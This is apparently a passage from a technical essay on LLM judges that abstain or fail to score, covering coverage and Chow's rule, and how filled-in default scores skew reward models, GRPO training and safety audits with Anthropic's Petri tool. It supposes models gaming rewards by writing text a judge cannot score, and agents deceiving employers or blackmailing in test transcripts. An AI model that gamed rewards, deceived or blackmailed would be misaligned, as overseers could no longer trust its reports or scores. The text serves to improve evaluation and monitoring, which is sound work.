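Averaged over the three kinds of missing input, GPT-5 mini abstained on 49% of items and Qwen3-VL on 54%. LLaVA-Critic, a model trained specifically to evaluate other models' answers, abstained on only 10%. Training on examples that always end in a score could explain the low rate, but Lee and colleagues did not investigate why it occurred.

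Some mismatches call for a low score rather than an abstention. An answer to an entirely different question is a bad answer, and GPT-5 mini lowered its scores for such answers by 99% of the possible amount. When the image was unrelated, it rarely abstained and lowered its scores by only 21% of the possible amount, compared with 12% when the image was missing, for the items it still scored.

The wording of the option may explain part of this. The prompt allowed N/A when the instruction or response was unclear, nonsensical or impossible to assess, which describes a blank question better than a blank image.

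In a separate test without the N/A option, Lee and colleagues told the judges to inspect the image, question and answer one by one before scoring. When the image was missing, GPT-5 mini lowered its scores by 37% of the possible amount, up from 11% without this instruction. When the question was missing, the reduction fell slightly, from 22% to 19%, and the judge's scores became a little less stable under harmless changes. Checking for evidence first helps with some gaps, but the prompt has to include a check for the input that is likely to be missing.

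### When the human labels are the problem

Abstentions can also reveal a flaw in a criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Jev abstained on 28 of 3,414 ratings with ordered levels. Seventeen of those abstentions were on a single criterion, whether a chatbot could recover from its own errors, which Jev applied to only 25 dialogues. The LLM judges' abstentions were also concentrated on that criterion.

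The criterion makes little sense for a chatbot that made no errors. The human raters had an N/A option and used it for 29 of their 125 ratings, usually noting that there was no error. Jev abstained on all seven dialogues where at least two raters had answered N/A, and on three of the ten where none had.

This agreement doesn't show in the benchmark's labels, because they leave out the N/A answers and average the rest. If four people answer N/A and the fifth answers "yes", the label is "yes". On the eight dialogues that Jev did rate, it always answered "no" and never matched the label. Rao and Callison-Burch think most of the numeric ratings came from people who had seen an error. If so, the labels measure how well the chatbot recovers when it makes an error, though the criterion doesn't state that condition.

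In another dataset, HelpSteer2, the human annotators had no way to abstain. Jev abstained on the factual correctness of eight replies, one of which was only "You're welcome! I'm glad I could help." Six of the eight had the highest human label, which means that all pertinent facts are included. Counting Jev's abstentions as errors would penalise it for declining to check facts that were mostly absent. Validating a judge's abstentions therefore requires labels from human annotators who could also abstain.

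The study also used two different abstention options. On yes-or-no criteria, the judges could answer "cannot assess" but were told to do so rarely, and none did. On ordered scales, the option was "Cannot assess / not applicable", which combines two situations. The criteria also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the wording mattered.

### Coverage, error and Chow's rule

Once a judge may abstain, its accuracy depends partly on which items it chooses to score. Two numbers are needed to describe it. Coverage is the share of items that received a real score, and the error among scored items is the share of those scores that are wrong:

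$$\text{coverage}=\frac{n_{\text{scored}}}{n},\qquad \text{error}=\frac{n_{\text{wrong}}}{n_{\text{scored}}}.$$

A judge can reduce its error by scoring only the easiest items, or reach full coverage by guessing. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) therefore treats lower coverage as a failure only when it also reports the error at that coverage.

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Let *p* be the probability that the judge's score is correct, and let *R*_c, *R*_w and *R*_a be the rewards for a correct score, a wrong score and an abstention. Scoring the item earns *pR*_c + (1 − *p*)*R*_w on average. This exceeds *R*_a when

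$$p>\frac{R_a-R_w}{R_c-R_w}.$$

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives an example in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. The threshold is then 0.5, so the judge should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

The same rule works with costs. If a wrong price score costs a company 5 euros and paying a person to read the review costs 1 euro, the rewards are 0 for a correct score, −5 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining. The threshold is then (−1 + 5)/(0 + 5) = 0.8.

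| Reviews | Probability that the score is correct | Expected cost of using the score | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.25 euros | Use the score |
| 250 | 0.70 | 1.50 euros | Ask a person |
| 150 | 0.40 | 3.00 euros | Ask a person |

Following the rule costs 600 × 0.25 + 400 × 1 = 550 euros. Using every score would cost 975 euros, and having a person read everything would cost 1,000. The judge's coverage is 60% and its error rate on the items it scores is 5%, compared with 19.5% if it scored everything.

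This example assumes that the person is always right and that the probabilities are accurate. It also depends on what "correct" means. Suppose 85% of customers whose reviews don't mention prices would rate them 3 if asked. If a correct score has to match the customer's opinion, then under Chow's rule the judge should record a 3 for every such review, because 0.85 is above the 0.8 threshold. If the review has to support the score, "no evidence" is the correct answer and should earn the full reward.

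*I-CALM* (2026) similarly distinguishes questions that are unanswerable or unsupported from those whose answer the model may not know. An annotation pipeline should use the status field for the first kind and a confidence threshold for the second. The threshold can also apply to the status, since a judge may be unsure whether "We'll save it for anniversaries" is a remark about price.

Many pipelines would refer uncertain items to a stronger model because it is cheaper than a person. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this by keeping Jev's confident verdicts and taking the rest from an LLM judge in the vendors' cheaper tier. Even with the best possible thresholds, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. The models tended to make the same mistakes. On Jev's most confident errors on ordered scales, 96% of the LLM verdicts repeated its wrong answer, about twice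 the rate expected if the errors were independent. A person may make different mistakes, but would still not see Jev's confident errors, because thresholds refer only uncertain items. Someone should therefore also read a random sample of the scores that the pipeline accepts.

### Prompts that reward guessing

Chow's rule also explains why penalising abstention encourages guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that many tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The threshold is then 0, so any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. If a prompt scores abstention below an error, for example at −0.5 points when an error scores 0, the threshold drops below 0 and the judge's best policy is to answer even when it is certain to be wrong. The bonus that made GPT-5.6 Luna supply more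 unsupported occupations also rewarded giving a label over abstaining.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being correct exceeds *t*. They tested four frontier models, which abstained more as *t* rose. But when *t* was 0.75 or 0.9, all four would have scored higher by always abstaining.

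*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the stated threshold from the effect of the prompt's wording. The main test used factual questions and 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by −0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, when it should have raised it.

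Abstention had little room to rise above 91%. But it rose by at most 3.4 points in four other open models, which abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions under the same line. In another test, Moon told the 12 versions how likely their answer was to be correct, so they did not have to estimate it, and they still barely responded to the threshold.

Other tests had broadly similar results. Moon, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty for errors grew, but fewer than the rule required. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items when the stated threshold was only 10%. *I-CALM* found that rewarding abstention affected models far more than increasing the penalty for errors.

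A more reliable method is to ask the judge for an answer and a confidence, and let software apply the threshold. Moon first adjusted the models' confidence using questions with known answers. Software then accepted 46% of the answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But the adjustment may not work on different data. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with more obscure topics, the software accepted too many answers at 0.75, and always abstaining would have scored higher. For restaurant reviews, the labelled examples used for the adjustment should therefore come from the same source and language as the rest of the dataset.

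After Moon trained one model to follow thresholds, it answered only 1% of questions at a threshold of 0.75. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to more than 93%. An annotation prompt that asks for a short answer could also make the judge abstain less often, so the abstention test should use the exact prompt planned for the final run.

### Too few abstentions and too many

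A judge with an abstention option can still answer when it should abstain, or abstain when it should answer. Surveys have the same problem, and offering "don't know" left most of the hidden "don't knows" in place. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures both errors in models, using 20 datasets. One example gives a dog's dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine the dog needs, without stating its weight. The paper reports recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and precision, the share of its abstentions that are justified.

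The main problem was that models abstained too rarely. When they did abstain, they were generally right to. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones, and two models with additional training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. These two sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. A carefully written system prompt made models abstain more often.

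These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones can do much better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained on every unstated occupation. Reasoning doesn't always hurt. In *MM-JudgeBias*, judges were generally more reliable with reasoning turned on, except for Qwen3-VL-8B.

Moon's results show the opposite failure, in which models abstain too often. Under the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7% to 9% of questions. The software with a threshold of 0.5 accepted 46% of their answers to the same questions, and 71% of those were correct. A judge that abstained this often would discard many usable reviews, while its few remaining scores would look excellent.

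A small test set can measure both errors for a particular judge. Suppose a person picks 100 reviews that never mention prices and 100 that clearly do. If the judge answers "no evidence" for 80 of the first group and 10 of the second, its abstentions have 80% recall and 89% precision (80/90). Precision would be lower in a full dataset where only 10% of reviews don't mention prices. Among 1,000 reviews from that dataset, the judge would correctly abstain on 80 of the 100 that don't mention prices and wrongly abstain on 90 of the other 900, so its precision would be 47% (80/170).

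### When dropping abstentions biases the average

Abstentions, like failed scores, often occur on difficult items, which can make a judge look more accurate than it is. GPT-4 Turbo's positions correlated at 0.94 with the human ratings for the 469 tweets it scored, while GPT-4's correlated at 0.90 for the 614 it scored. The extra tweets may have been harder to place, so a fair comparison would use only the tweets that both models scored.

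Coverage can also differ between groups. GPT-4o scored 56% of the Democratic tweets and 67% of the Republican ones. For one version of the open model Mixtral 8x7B, the figures were 30% and 56%. If the unscored tweets are about sports and local festivals, leaving them out doesn't distort the measured position of political tweets. But if they are political and ambiguous, leaving them out may make a party look more extreme than it is.

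Consider a senator with 100 tweets. In 40 of them the position is clear and averages 80. Another 30 are political but hard to place, with a true average of 55, and 30 are about school visits. The average position of the political tweets is

$$\frac{40\times80+30\times55}{70}\approx 69.$$

If the judge abstains on the last two groups and the analyst drops both, the result is 80. Filling all 60 gaps with 50 gives 62. The analyst should drop the school visits and have people score the 30 ambiguous tweets, or a random sample of them. If that is too expensive, the analyst can use weighting or worst-case bounds for those 30, but has to know which ones they are. A status field combined with a confidence threshold would identify them, but a plain "NA" for both groups would not.

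### What to report with the average

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* recommends reporting the abstention rate next to accuracy, separately for each type of problem. For annotation, the report should also separate the reasons. For example, 1,000 restaurant reviews might produce these results:

| Result | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Scored, with a mean of 3.9 | 640 |
| No evidence | 250 |
| Not applicable | 10 |
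| Judge too uncertain, not yet read by a person | 60 |
| Failed | 40 |

Coverage is 64%, but most of the missing scores are for reviews that don't discuss prices. If the judge's "no evidence" answers are right, at most 100 of the unscored reviews could have been scored. Coverage among reviews that do or might discuss prices is therefore at least 640/740, or 86%. A judge that failed on 300 reviews could also have 64% overall coverage, but its mean would be much less trustworthy.

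Analysts should report the same counts for every group they compare, such as English and Finnish reviews. They should also report the error among scored items, estimated from a human-checked sample, and the recall and precision of the abstentions. The report should include the exact wording of the abstention option, because adding one line changed abstention by 71 points in Moon's experiment. It should also include any confidence threshold and the data used to set it.

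## What filled-in scores do to reward models and training

A wrong 3 distorts an average when an analyst uses scores to describe a set of texts, but it changes how a model behaves when a developer trains on those scores. The developer may use them to build a reward model, or may let an LLM judge score responses directly during training. The formulas behind both methods show which way a default value pushes a model, but not how far it would move a real one. The nearest measurement of that comes from models that read chest X-rays.

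### Averages over criteria

Training usually needs a single number for each response, but many rubrics have several criteria. Suppose a user asks for a café name, and a judge rates two responses from 1 to 5. Response A suggests a good name and makes no factual claims. Response B suggests a duller name and adds a correct fact about the history of coffee.

| | Follows instructions | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Average with 3 filled in | Average of applicable criteria |
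|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 5 | 5 | Not applicable | 4.33 | 5.00 |
| Response B | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 | 4.67 |

B ranks first if the empty cell counts as a 3, but A ranks first if the software averages only the applicable criteria. A reward model trained on the ranking with the filled-in 3 could learn to prefer responses with unrequested facts, because adding a correct fact changes the 3 to a 5 and raises the average by 0.67 points.

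Averaging only the applicable criteria has the opposite side effect. If A had added a fact that earned a 4 for truthfulness, its average would have dropped from 5.00 to 4.67. Training on this average can therefore discourage factual claims unless they are likely to get a perfect score. The software could instead compare the responses only on the criteria that apply to both, which gives A 5.0 and B 4.5. But that comparison leaves out truthfulness, so B would still get 4.5 if its fact were false.

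Rewording the criterion avoids this choice. The question "Is the response free of false claims?" has an answer for both responses, so A gets a 5 and the averages are 5.00 and 4.67. B gains nothing from its extra fact and would lose points for a false claim.

Rewording doesn't help if A did make a factual claim and the judge failed to score it. In that case, A ranks first only if the missing score is a 5, and ties if it is a 4. The ranking stays unknown until someone scores A again.

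*VAHBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that make long videos, averages an agent's scores for reliability and honesty. An agent with 0.8 for reliability and 0 for honesty gets 0.4. If honesty was not measured, the same agent gets 0.8, with a warning that this number does not certify honesty. A training program that kept the number but dropped the warning would favour agents whose honesty check never ran.

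*PsyInterviewee* (2026), a test of simulated mental health interviews, combines three items with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If any item is missing, the combined score is missing too, and the rules forbid filling the gap or changing the weights. In training, this would mean skipping the response and losing data. If each item failed independently 5% of the time, 14% of the combined scores would be missing.

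### The four ratings in UltraFeedback

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used averages over criteria to build a training dataset. They collected 63,967 instructions and four model responses to each. GPT-4 then rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Honesty here means that a model expresses uncertainty when it doesn't know something. Cui and colleagues had chosen many of the instructions to test only instruction-following and helpfulness, but GPT-4 rated the responses to those on all four criteria.

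The reward model was trained on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, selected by the average of each response's four ratings. If one of the four ratings is a filled-in 3 that should have been a 1 or a 5, the average is off by half a point. This can reverse the order of two responses whose true averages are less than half a point apart.

The training formula also sets a margin by which the reward model should score the chosen response higher, and this margin grows with the gap between the averages. In the café example, the responses are a third of a point apart under both rules, so the reward model would learn to prefer the wrong response by the same margin it should have learned for the right one.

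A filled-in score can also remove a pair from the training data. Each of the 63,967 instructions has four responses, which form six pairs, so there are 383,802 possible pairs. Cui and colleagues trained on 340,025 of them. Each training pair needs a winner, so most of the rest were probably ties. A filled-in 3 can create a tie, which removes a pair, or break one, which adds a pair with an arbitrary winner.

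The averages then spread to other datasets. Hugging Face's list *preference datasets for dpo* includes a version of UltraFeedback in which the average of the four ratings determines the chosen response. *Helpful or Safe?* describes how a widely used version reduces the ratings to one verdict per prompt. Someone who downloads only the verdicts can't tell whether truthfulness or a meaningless honesty rating decided them.

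Newer pipelines can have the same weakness. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) rates the same four aspects, and its prompt tells the judge to output only a whole number from 1 to 5. If a user asks for a list in alphabetical order, the judge still has to rate the list's honesty.

Cui and colleagues measured how a change of labels affects a reward model. They trained one version on the averages and another on a single overall rating that GPT-4 gave each response separately. In both versions, more than half of the training pairs came from the same additional datasets. Across four test sets, the version trained on averages agreed with human preferences 71.0% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the other. On one test set, the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missing ratings. But since replacing all of the UltraFeedback labels changed accuracy by only a few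 points, a small share of filled-in 3s may be hard to notice in overall accuracy.

### False ties in a reward model

Many reward models learn from pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the reward model gives A a score that is *d* points higher than B's, then

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

Let *t* be the recorded result, with 1 for a win by A, 0 for a win by B and 0.5 for a tie. Training tries to minimise the loss, a measure of how badly the probability fits the result:

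$$L=-t\log\sigma(d)-(1-t)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial d}=\sigma(d)-t.$$

The second expression is the gradient, the slope of the loss. Training moves *d* in the opposite direction, so a positive gradient brings the scores closer together. For a tie, the gradient is zero only when the scores are equal.

Suppose A really is better and the reward model already scores it 2 points higher, which corresponds to an 88% chance of winning. The effect of the next label depends on what the pipeline records:

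| Recorded result | *t* | Gradient | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 1 | −0.12 | Grows slightly |
| Tie | 0.5 | +0.38 | Shrinks |
| B wins | 0 | +0.88 | Shrinks fast |
| Nothing, because the software skips the pair | – | 0 | Stays the same |

If the judge failed and the software recorded a tie, this false tie pushes about three times as hard as a correct label would, and in the opposite direction. The third row can also come from a failed score. If A deserves a 5 but gets a filled-in 3, and B gets a real 4, the software records a win for B.

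Over many similar pairs, the reward model settles where these pushes balance. If the judge fails on a share *q* of the pairs and the true chance that A wins is *p*, the difference settles where

$$\sigma(d)=(1-q)\,p+\frac{q}{2}.$$

With *p* at 88%, the difference should be 2. It settles at 1.68 if 10% of the pairs are false ties, at 1.42 if 20% are, and at 0.99 if 40% are.

A still ranks first in all these cases, even with false ties. Developers sometimes use label smoothing, which pulls labels towards 0.5, to keep a model from becoming overconfident from noisy data. False ties would have the same effect if the judge failed equally often on every kind of pair.

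But judges tend to fail more on some kinds of text than on others. Suppose a judge never fails on ordinary requests but refuses to compare 40% of the pairs about dangerous ones. Giving dangerous instructions should lower a response's score by 2 points, but the reward model learns a penalty of about 1. If the instructions also make the response more useful, which adds 1.5 points, it should score 0.5 points lower than a safe one. With the weakened penalty, it scores about 0.5 points higher. This calculation assumes that the reward model simply adds the two effects, which real ones do only roughly.

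Skipping the failed pairs would keep the penalty at 2 points, as long as the judge's failures don't depend on which response is better. Statisticians have extended the Bradley-Terry model with a separate probability for ties, but a false tie still pulls the scores together, because ties in the extended model are still most likely between equally good responses.

### Rewards that compare responses within a group

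In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to write responses like those with high rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common version. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a training tool, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the software computes an advantage for each:

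$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward of response *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group. Training makes a response with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. Users can turn off the division by the standard deviation.

Suppose four responses are equally good. The judge gives three of them a 1 but fails to score the fourth, so the software records 0.5 for it. The mean is 0.875, which gives the fourth response an advantage of 0.5 − 0.875 = −0.375, or −1.5 if the training method also divides by the standard deviation of 0.25. Either way, training makes this response less likely, although nothing is wrong with it.

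| Rewards, with the filled-in value last | Advantage of the last response, without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | −0.375 | −1.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.9 | −0.075 | −1.5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | +0.375 | +1.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows that a milder default doesn't help when the software divides by the standard deviation. A smaller gap shrinks the standard deviation in proportion, so the advantage stays the same. In a group of eight with seven equal rewards, any lower value for the eighth gives it an advantage of about −2.5.

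The response in the third row may be as bad as the others, but it is rewarded because the judge failed to score it. If a model's responses usually earn less than 0.5, the model can increase its reward by writing text that the judge can't score.

How much harm this does depends on what causes the failures. If response *y* fails with probability *p*(*y*) and otherwise earns *r*(*y*), its average reward is

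$$\big(1-p(y)\big)\,r(y)+0.5\,p(y).$$

If the judge is equally likely to fail on every response, filling in 0.5 for each failure keeps the average rewards in the same order but adds noise and shrinks the differences between them. The effect is different if the judge fails on 10% of short responses and 40% of long ones. When both kinds should score 0.9, short responses average 0.86 and long ones 0.74, so the model learns to write less. When both should score 0.2, the averages are 0.23 and 0.32, so it learns to write more.

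One remedy is to fill the gap with the average of the other rewards in the group, as in the last row of the table. The unscored response always has an advantage of zero. If three rewards are 1, 0 and 1 and the fourth is missing, the filled-in value is 0.67. Filling in this value still makes the standard deviation too small, which inflates the other three advantages by about 22%. The software can avoid this by leaving the unscored response out of the calculation.

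Neither method is right if the response caused the missing score. If the judge timed out because the model kept repeating itself, an advantage of zero would not discourage the repetition. A separate check for repetition could give such responses a low reward that the developer can explain.

### One failed comparison in a group of eight

*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives all eight responses in a group "a neutral common reward" if the judge still hasn't returned a valid reply for a required comparison after three attempts. Normally, the judge compares every pair of responses on each of three to five criteria. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the software combines each response's win rates into one reward between 0 and 1.

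With equal rewards, every advantage is zero, so the group has no effect on what the model learns about quality. No response suffers for the judge's failure. But the other comparisons in the group go to waste too, and a group needs 112 of them on average. If each comparison fails independently after its retries, the share of lost groups is:

| Failure rate per call | One criterion per call (112 calls) | All criteria in one call (28 calls) |
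|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 3% |
| 1% | 68% | 25% |

The second column of results is for a variant that Shen and colleagues also tested, which used 74% fewer tokens for judging than the full version. It averaged 62.23 across four benchmarks, compared with 63.02 for the full version. At a failure rate of 1%, it would also keep more than twice as many groups. The retries may not lower the failure rate much, because they set the judge to always pick the most probable next token.

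A narrower rule would record only the failed comparison as a tie. Each response has seven opponents, so one false tie shifts two win rates by 0.5/7, or about 0.07, on a single criterion. Whether that small error is better than losing the group depends on how often comparisons fail and which responses they involve. Shen and colleagues' benchmark results compare ways of combining the judge's verdicts, so they don't show the effect of the fallback rule.

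The neutral reward also has a legitimate use when all eight responses tie on every criterion. The formula for the combined reward is then undefined, so the software assigns 0.5 to each response. This is appropriate because the model should learn nothing about quality from such a group.

### When a missing reward counts as zero

TRL, Hugging Face's software for training language models, lets a reward function return `None` for a response that it can't or shouldn't score. According to the documentation, the GRPO trainer ignores these values. The code in *grpo_trainer.py* adds up the rewards from all functions and leaves out the missing ones, which has the same effect as counting them as 0.

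Recording a missing reward as 0 is harmless when the reward function doesn't apply to any response to a prompt. If one function grades mathematics and another grades code, every response to a mathematics problem gets the same 0 from the code function, so the differences between their rewards don't change.

Recording a missing reward as 0 matters when only one response in a group lacks a reward. Suppose a format check gives all four responses a 1, and the judge gives three of them another 1 but fails to score the fourth. The sums are 2, 2, 2 and 1. The fourth response's advantage is −0.75, or −1.5 after dividing by the group's standard deviation, the same as if the judge had given it the lowest score.

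On a scale from −1 to 1, the same rule fills in the midpoint. In one example from the documentation, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. If the grader returned `None` for some answers to a problem, those answers would count as halfway between right and wrong.

When every reward function returns `None` for a response, TRL prints a warning, gives the response a reward of 0 and continues. The example in the documentation would trigger this warning because its dataset labels programming problems "code", while the function that should grade them looks for "coding". Both functions therefore return `None` for every programming problem, all the responses get 0, and the model learns nothing from them. A developer who overlooked the warning could believe the model had trained on both subjects.

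TRL also has a mode, `normalize_then_sum`, that handles missing rewards better. It normalizes each function's rewards within the group, ignoring the missing ones, and then adds up the results. A missing reward still counts as 0, but 0 is now the group's average. In the example with the format check, the fourth response would get the same total as the others.

Comparing two averages that TRL records can reveal missing rewards. The average for each function leaves out missing values, while the average total counts them as 0. In the example, the format check and the judge both average 1, but the total averages 1.75 instead of 2 because the judge didn't score one response in four. TRL also reports how often all responses in a group have the same total. Hugging Face interprets identical totals as a sign that the answers were all correct or all incorrect, but a mislabelled dataset would also make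 them more common.

### Neutral steps in mathematical solutions

Some reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to mathematics problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, they explain that neutral was for ambiguous steps, such as one that was subtly misleading or one that was technically valid but a poor idea.

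A neutral label in PRM800K means that someone read the step and had doubts about its quality. Lightman and colleagues allowed neutral labels so that they could decide later how to treat such steps. Their reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Counting neutral steps as correct worked slightly better than counting them as incorrect.

The dataset also contains unlabelled steps, because labellers in the main part of the project stopped at the first mistake. If software labelled these steps "neutral" and then counted neutral steps as correct, the reward model would learn to treat the steps after a mistake as correct.

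A midpoint would cause a different problem in this formula. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and eight of them each have a 99% probability of being correct. If the other two also get 99%, the solution scores 0.90. If they get 0.5 because their scores are missing, it scores 0.23. Each 0.5 halves the product, and only a value of 1 would leave it unchanged.

Later researchers often replaced the human labels with automatic ones. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues had a model finish the solution several times from a given step. One version of their label is the share of attempts that reach the correct answer. A 0.5 then means that half of the attempts succeeded, not that the step is ambiguous or that a judgement is missing. But timeouts can also produce a 0.5. If four of eight attempts succeed and the other four time out, software that counts timeouts as wrong answers would record 0.5,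 although the true share could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

### Measured effects of uncertain labels on X-rays

The effects on reward models and GRPO described so far follow from formulas and invented failure rates. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of training the same kind of model under different rules for uncertain labels. Its dataset contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. Software used the radiologists' reports to label each of 14 findings as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned.

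Irvin and colleagues then trained image models that treated the uncertain labels differently, and tested them on 200 cases that three radiologists had labelled. Each result below is the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Treatment of uncertain labels | Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | Enlarged heart | Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) |
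|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 |
| Count them as absent | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 |
| Count them as present | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 |
| Make them a separate category | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 |

No rule was best for every condition. Counting uncertain labels as present gave the best result for collapsed lung tissue and the worst for consolidation. Some of the differences could be chance, since the test set was small, but for collapsed lung tissue the difference between counting uncertain labels as present and counting them as absent was statistically significant. For enlarged hearts, the advantage of giving uncertain labels a separate category over leaving them out was also statistically significant.

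The wording of the reports may explain this. A radiologist who writes "possible atelectasis" often has good reason to suspect it, so "present" is usually the better guess. Uncertain labels for enlarged hearts include many borderline cases, which a separate category can represent. Giving every uncertain label the same value loses this difference in what radiologists mean.

An uncertain label differs from a missing one because the radiologist did discuss the finding. Irvin and colleagues counted a condition as absent if the report never mentioned it, which is defensible for the same reason as with the health inspector's report on mice. Their experiment also didn't test recording uncertain labels as 0.5, and image models may react differently from reward models.

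A similar experiment with reward models would be straightforward. A researcher could take a complete set of comparisons, delete 10% of the results for long responses, and train three reward models: one with the deleted results recorded as ties, one with those pairs skipped, and one on the complete data. Testing all three on the same human preferences, separately for long and short responses, would show how much of the calculated damage occurs in practice.

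## What filled-in scores do to safety evaluation and monitoring

AI developers also use LLM judges to look for misconduct in tests before a model's release and in records of its behaviour afterwards. Most of these judges rate how severe a behaviour is, so a transcript that shows none of it gets the lowest score, which can hide missing evidence just as a midpoint can.

Suppose an AI agent handles a company's invoices, and a judge rates from 1 to 10 how badly the agent deceived its employer. In one transcript, the agent pays an invoice twice, the manager asks what happened, and the agent admits the mistake. The judge looks for deception, finds none and gives a 1. In another transcript, the agent sorts invoices by date and nobody asks it anything. This also gets a 1, but the agent had no occasion to deceive anyone. In a third, the agent reports that it has paid every invoice, but the transcript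 doesn't include the payment log. If the judge gives this a 1, it hasn't seen the evidence that would expose a lie.

Only the admission is evidence that the agent is honest.

### Behaviour that had no occasion to appear

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for testing models for misconduct, in October 2025, and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor model receives a short description of a scenario, called a seed, and plays the user. The tested model responds, and a judge scores the transcript. The current version comes with more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), according to Meridian Labs' overview, *Inspect Petri*.

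By default, Petri's judge rates each transcript on all dimensions. Petri's *Scorer*, the documentation of the original judge, gives a scale from 1 to 10 with no separate value for transcripts in which a behavior had no occasion to arise. Its example of a custom dimension defines 1 as "no power-seeking". A conversation without tools is therefore still scored for broken tool use, and a test of sycophancy is still scored for facilitating terrorism.

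A score of 1 accurately describes such a transcript, just as the lowest toxicity score accurately describes a comment about growing tomatoes. It also does no harm in Petri's original use. Anthropic says the scores help researchers search and filter for the most interesting transcripts. A 2026 post on Anthropic's alignment blog presents misconduct found with Petri as case studies, after people had read the transcripts, and a case study needs only one convincing transcript rather than a rate across many.

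*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) notes that researchers have since extended Petri to measure how often behaviours occur, and a frequency needs a denominator. If 40 of 1,000 transcripts give a model an opportunity for blackmail and it blackmails someone in 10 of those, it does so in 1% of all transcripts but in 25% of those where it had the opportunity.

The difference is also large when the model never blackmails anyone. If it would do so with probability *r* on each occasion, the chance of seeing no case in *n* occasions is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for *r*:

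$$r = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

The limit is 0.3% with *n* = 1,000 and 7.2% with *n* = 40. An analyst who counts all 1,000 transcripts as tests would claim far more safety than the 40 real tests support.

Filled-in scores also dilute averages. If 5 of 170 seeds give a model occasion to misbehave, and it scores 8 on those and 1 on the rest, its average is 1.2, compared with 1.0 for a model that never misbehaves. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises users to compare runs instead of relying on absolute scores, because a judge's scores on different dimensions are not perfectly comparable. Comparing runs also helps with diluted averages if both models get the same occasions, but they may not, because Petri's auditor improvises and may go back and try again when the tested model resists. If another model gets 10 occasions and also scores 8 on each, its average is 1.4, although it behaves no worse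 when it has the chance.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) examined Petri's 38 dimensions and found that some "do not fire at all". If a dimension never scores above 1, the tested models may behave well, or the seeds may never have tested them on it. The judge's explanations don't show which, because the judge justifies only scores above 1.

Petri has dimensions for the quality of the audit itself, such as whether the auditor failed to set up a coherent scenario or got stuck in a loop. Meridian Labs tells users to check these first and to drop or rerun failed audits. This removes transcripts that tested nothing, but it doesn't remove the 1 for blackmail from a transcript that successfully tested only sycophancy.

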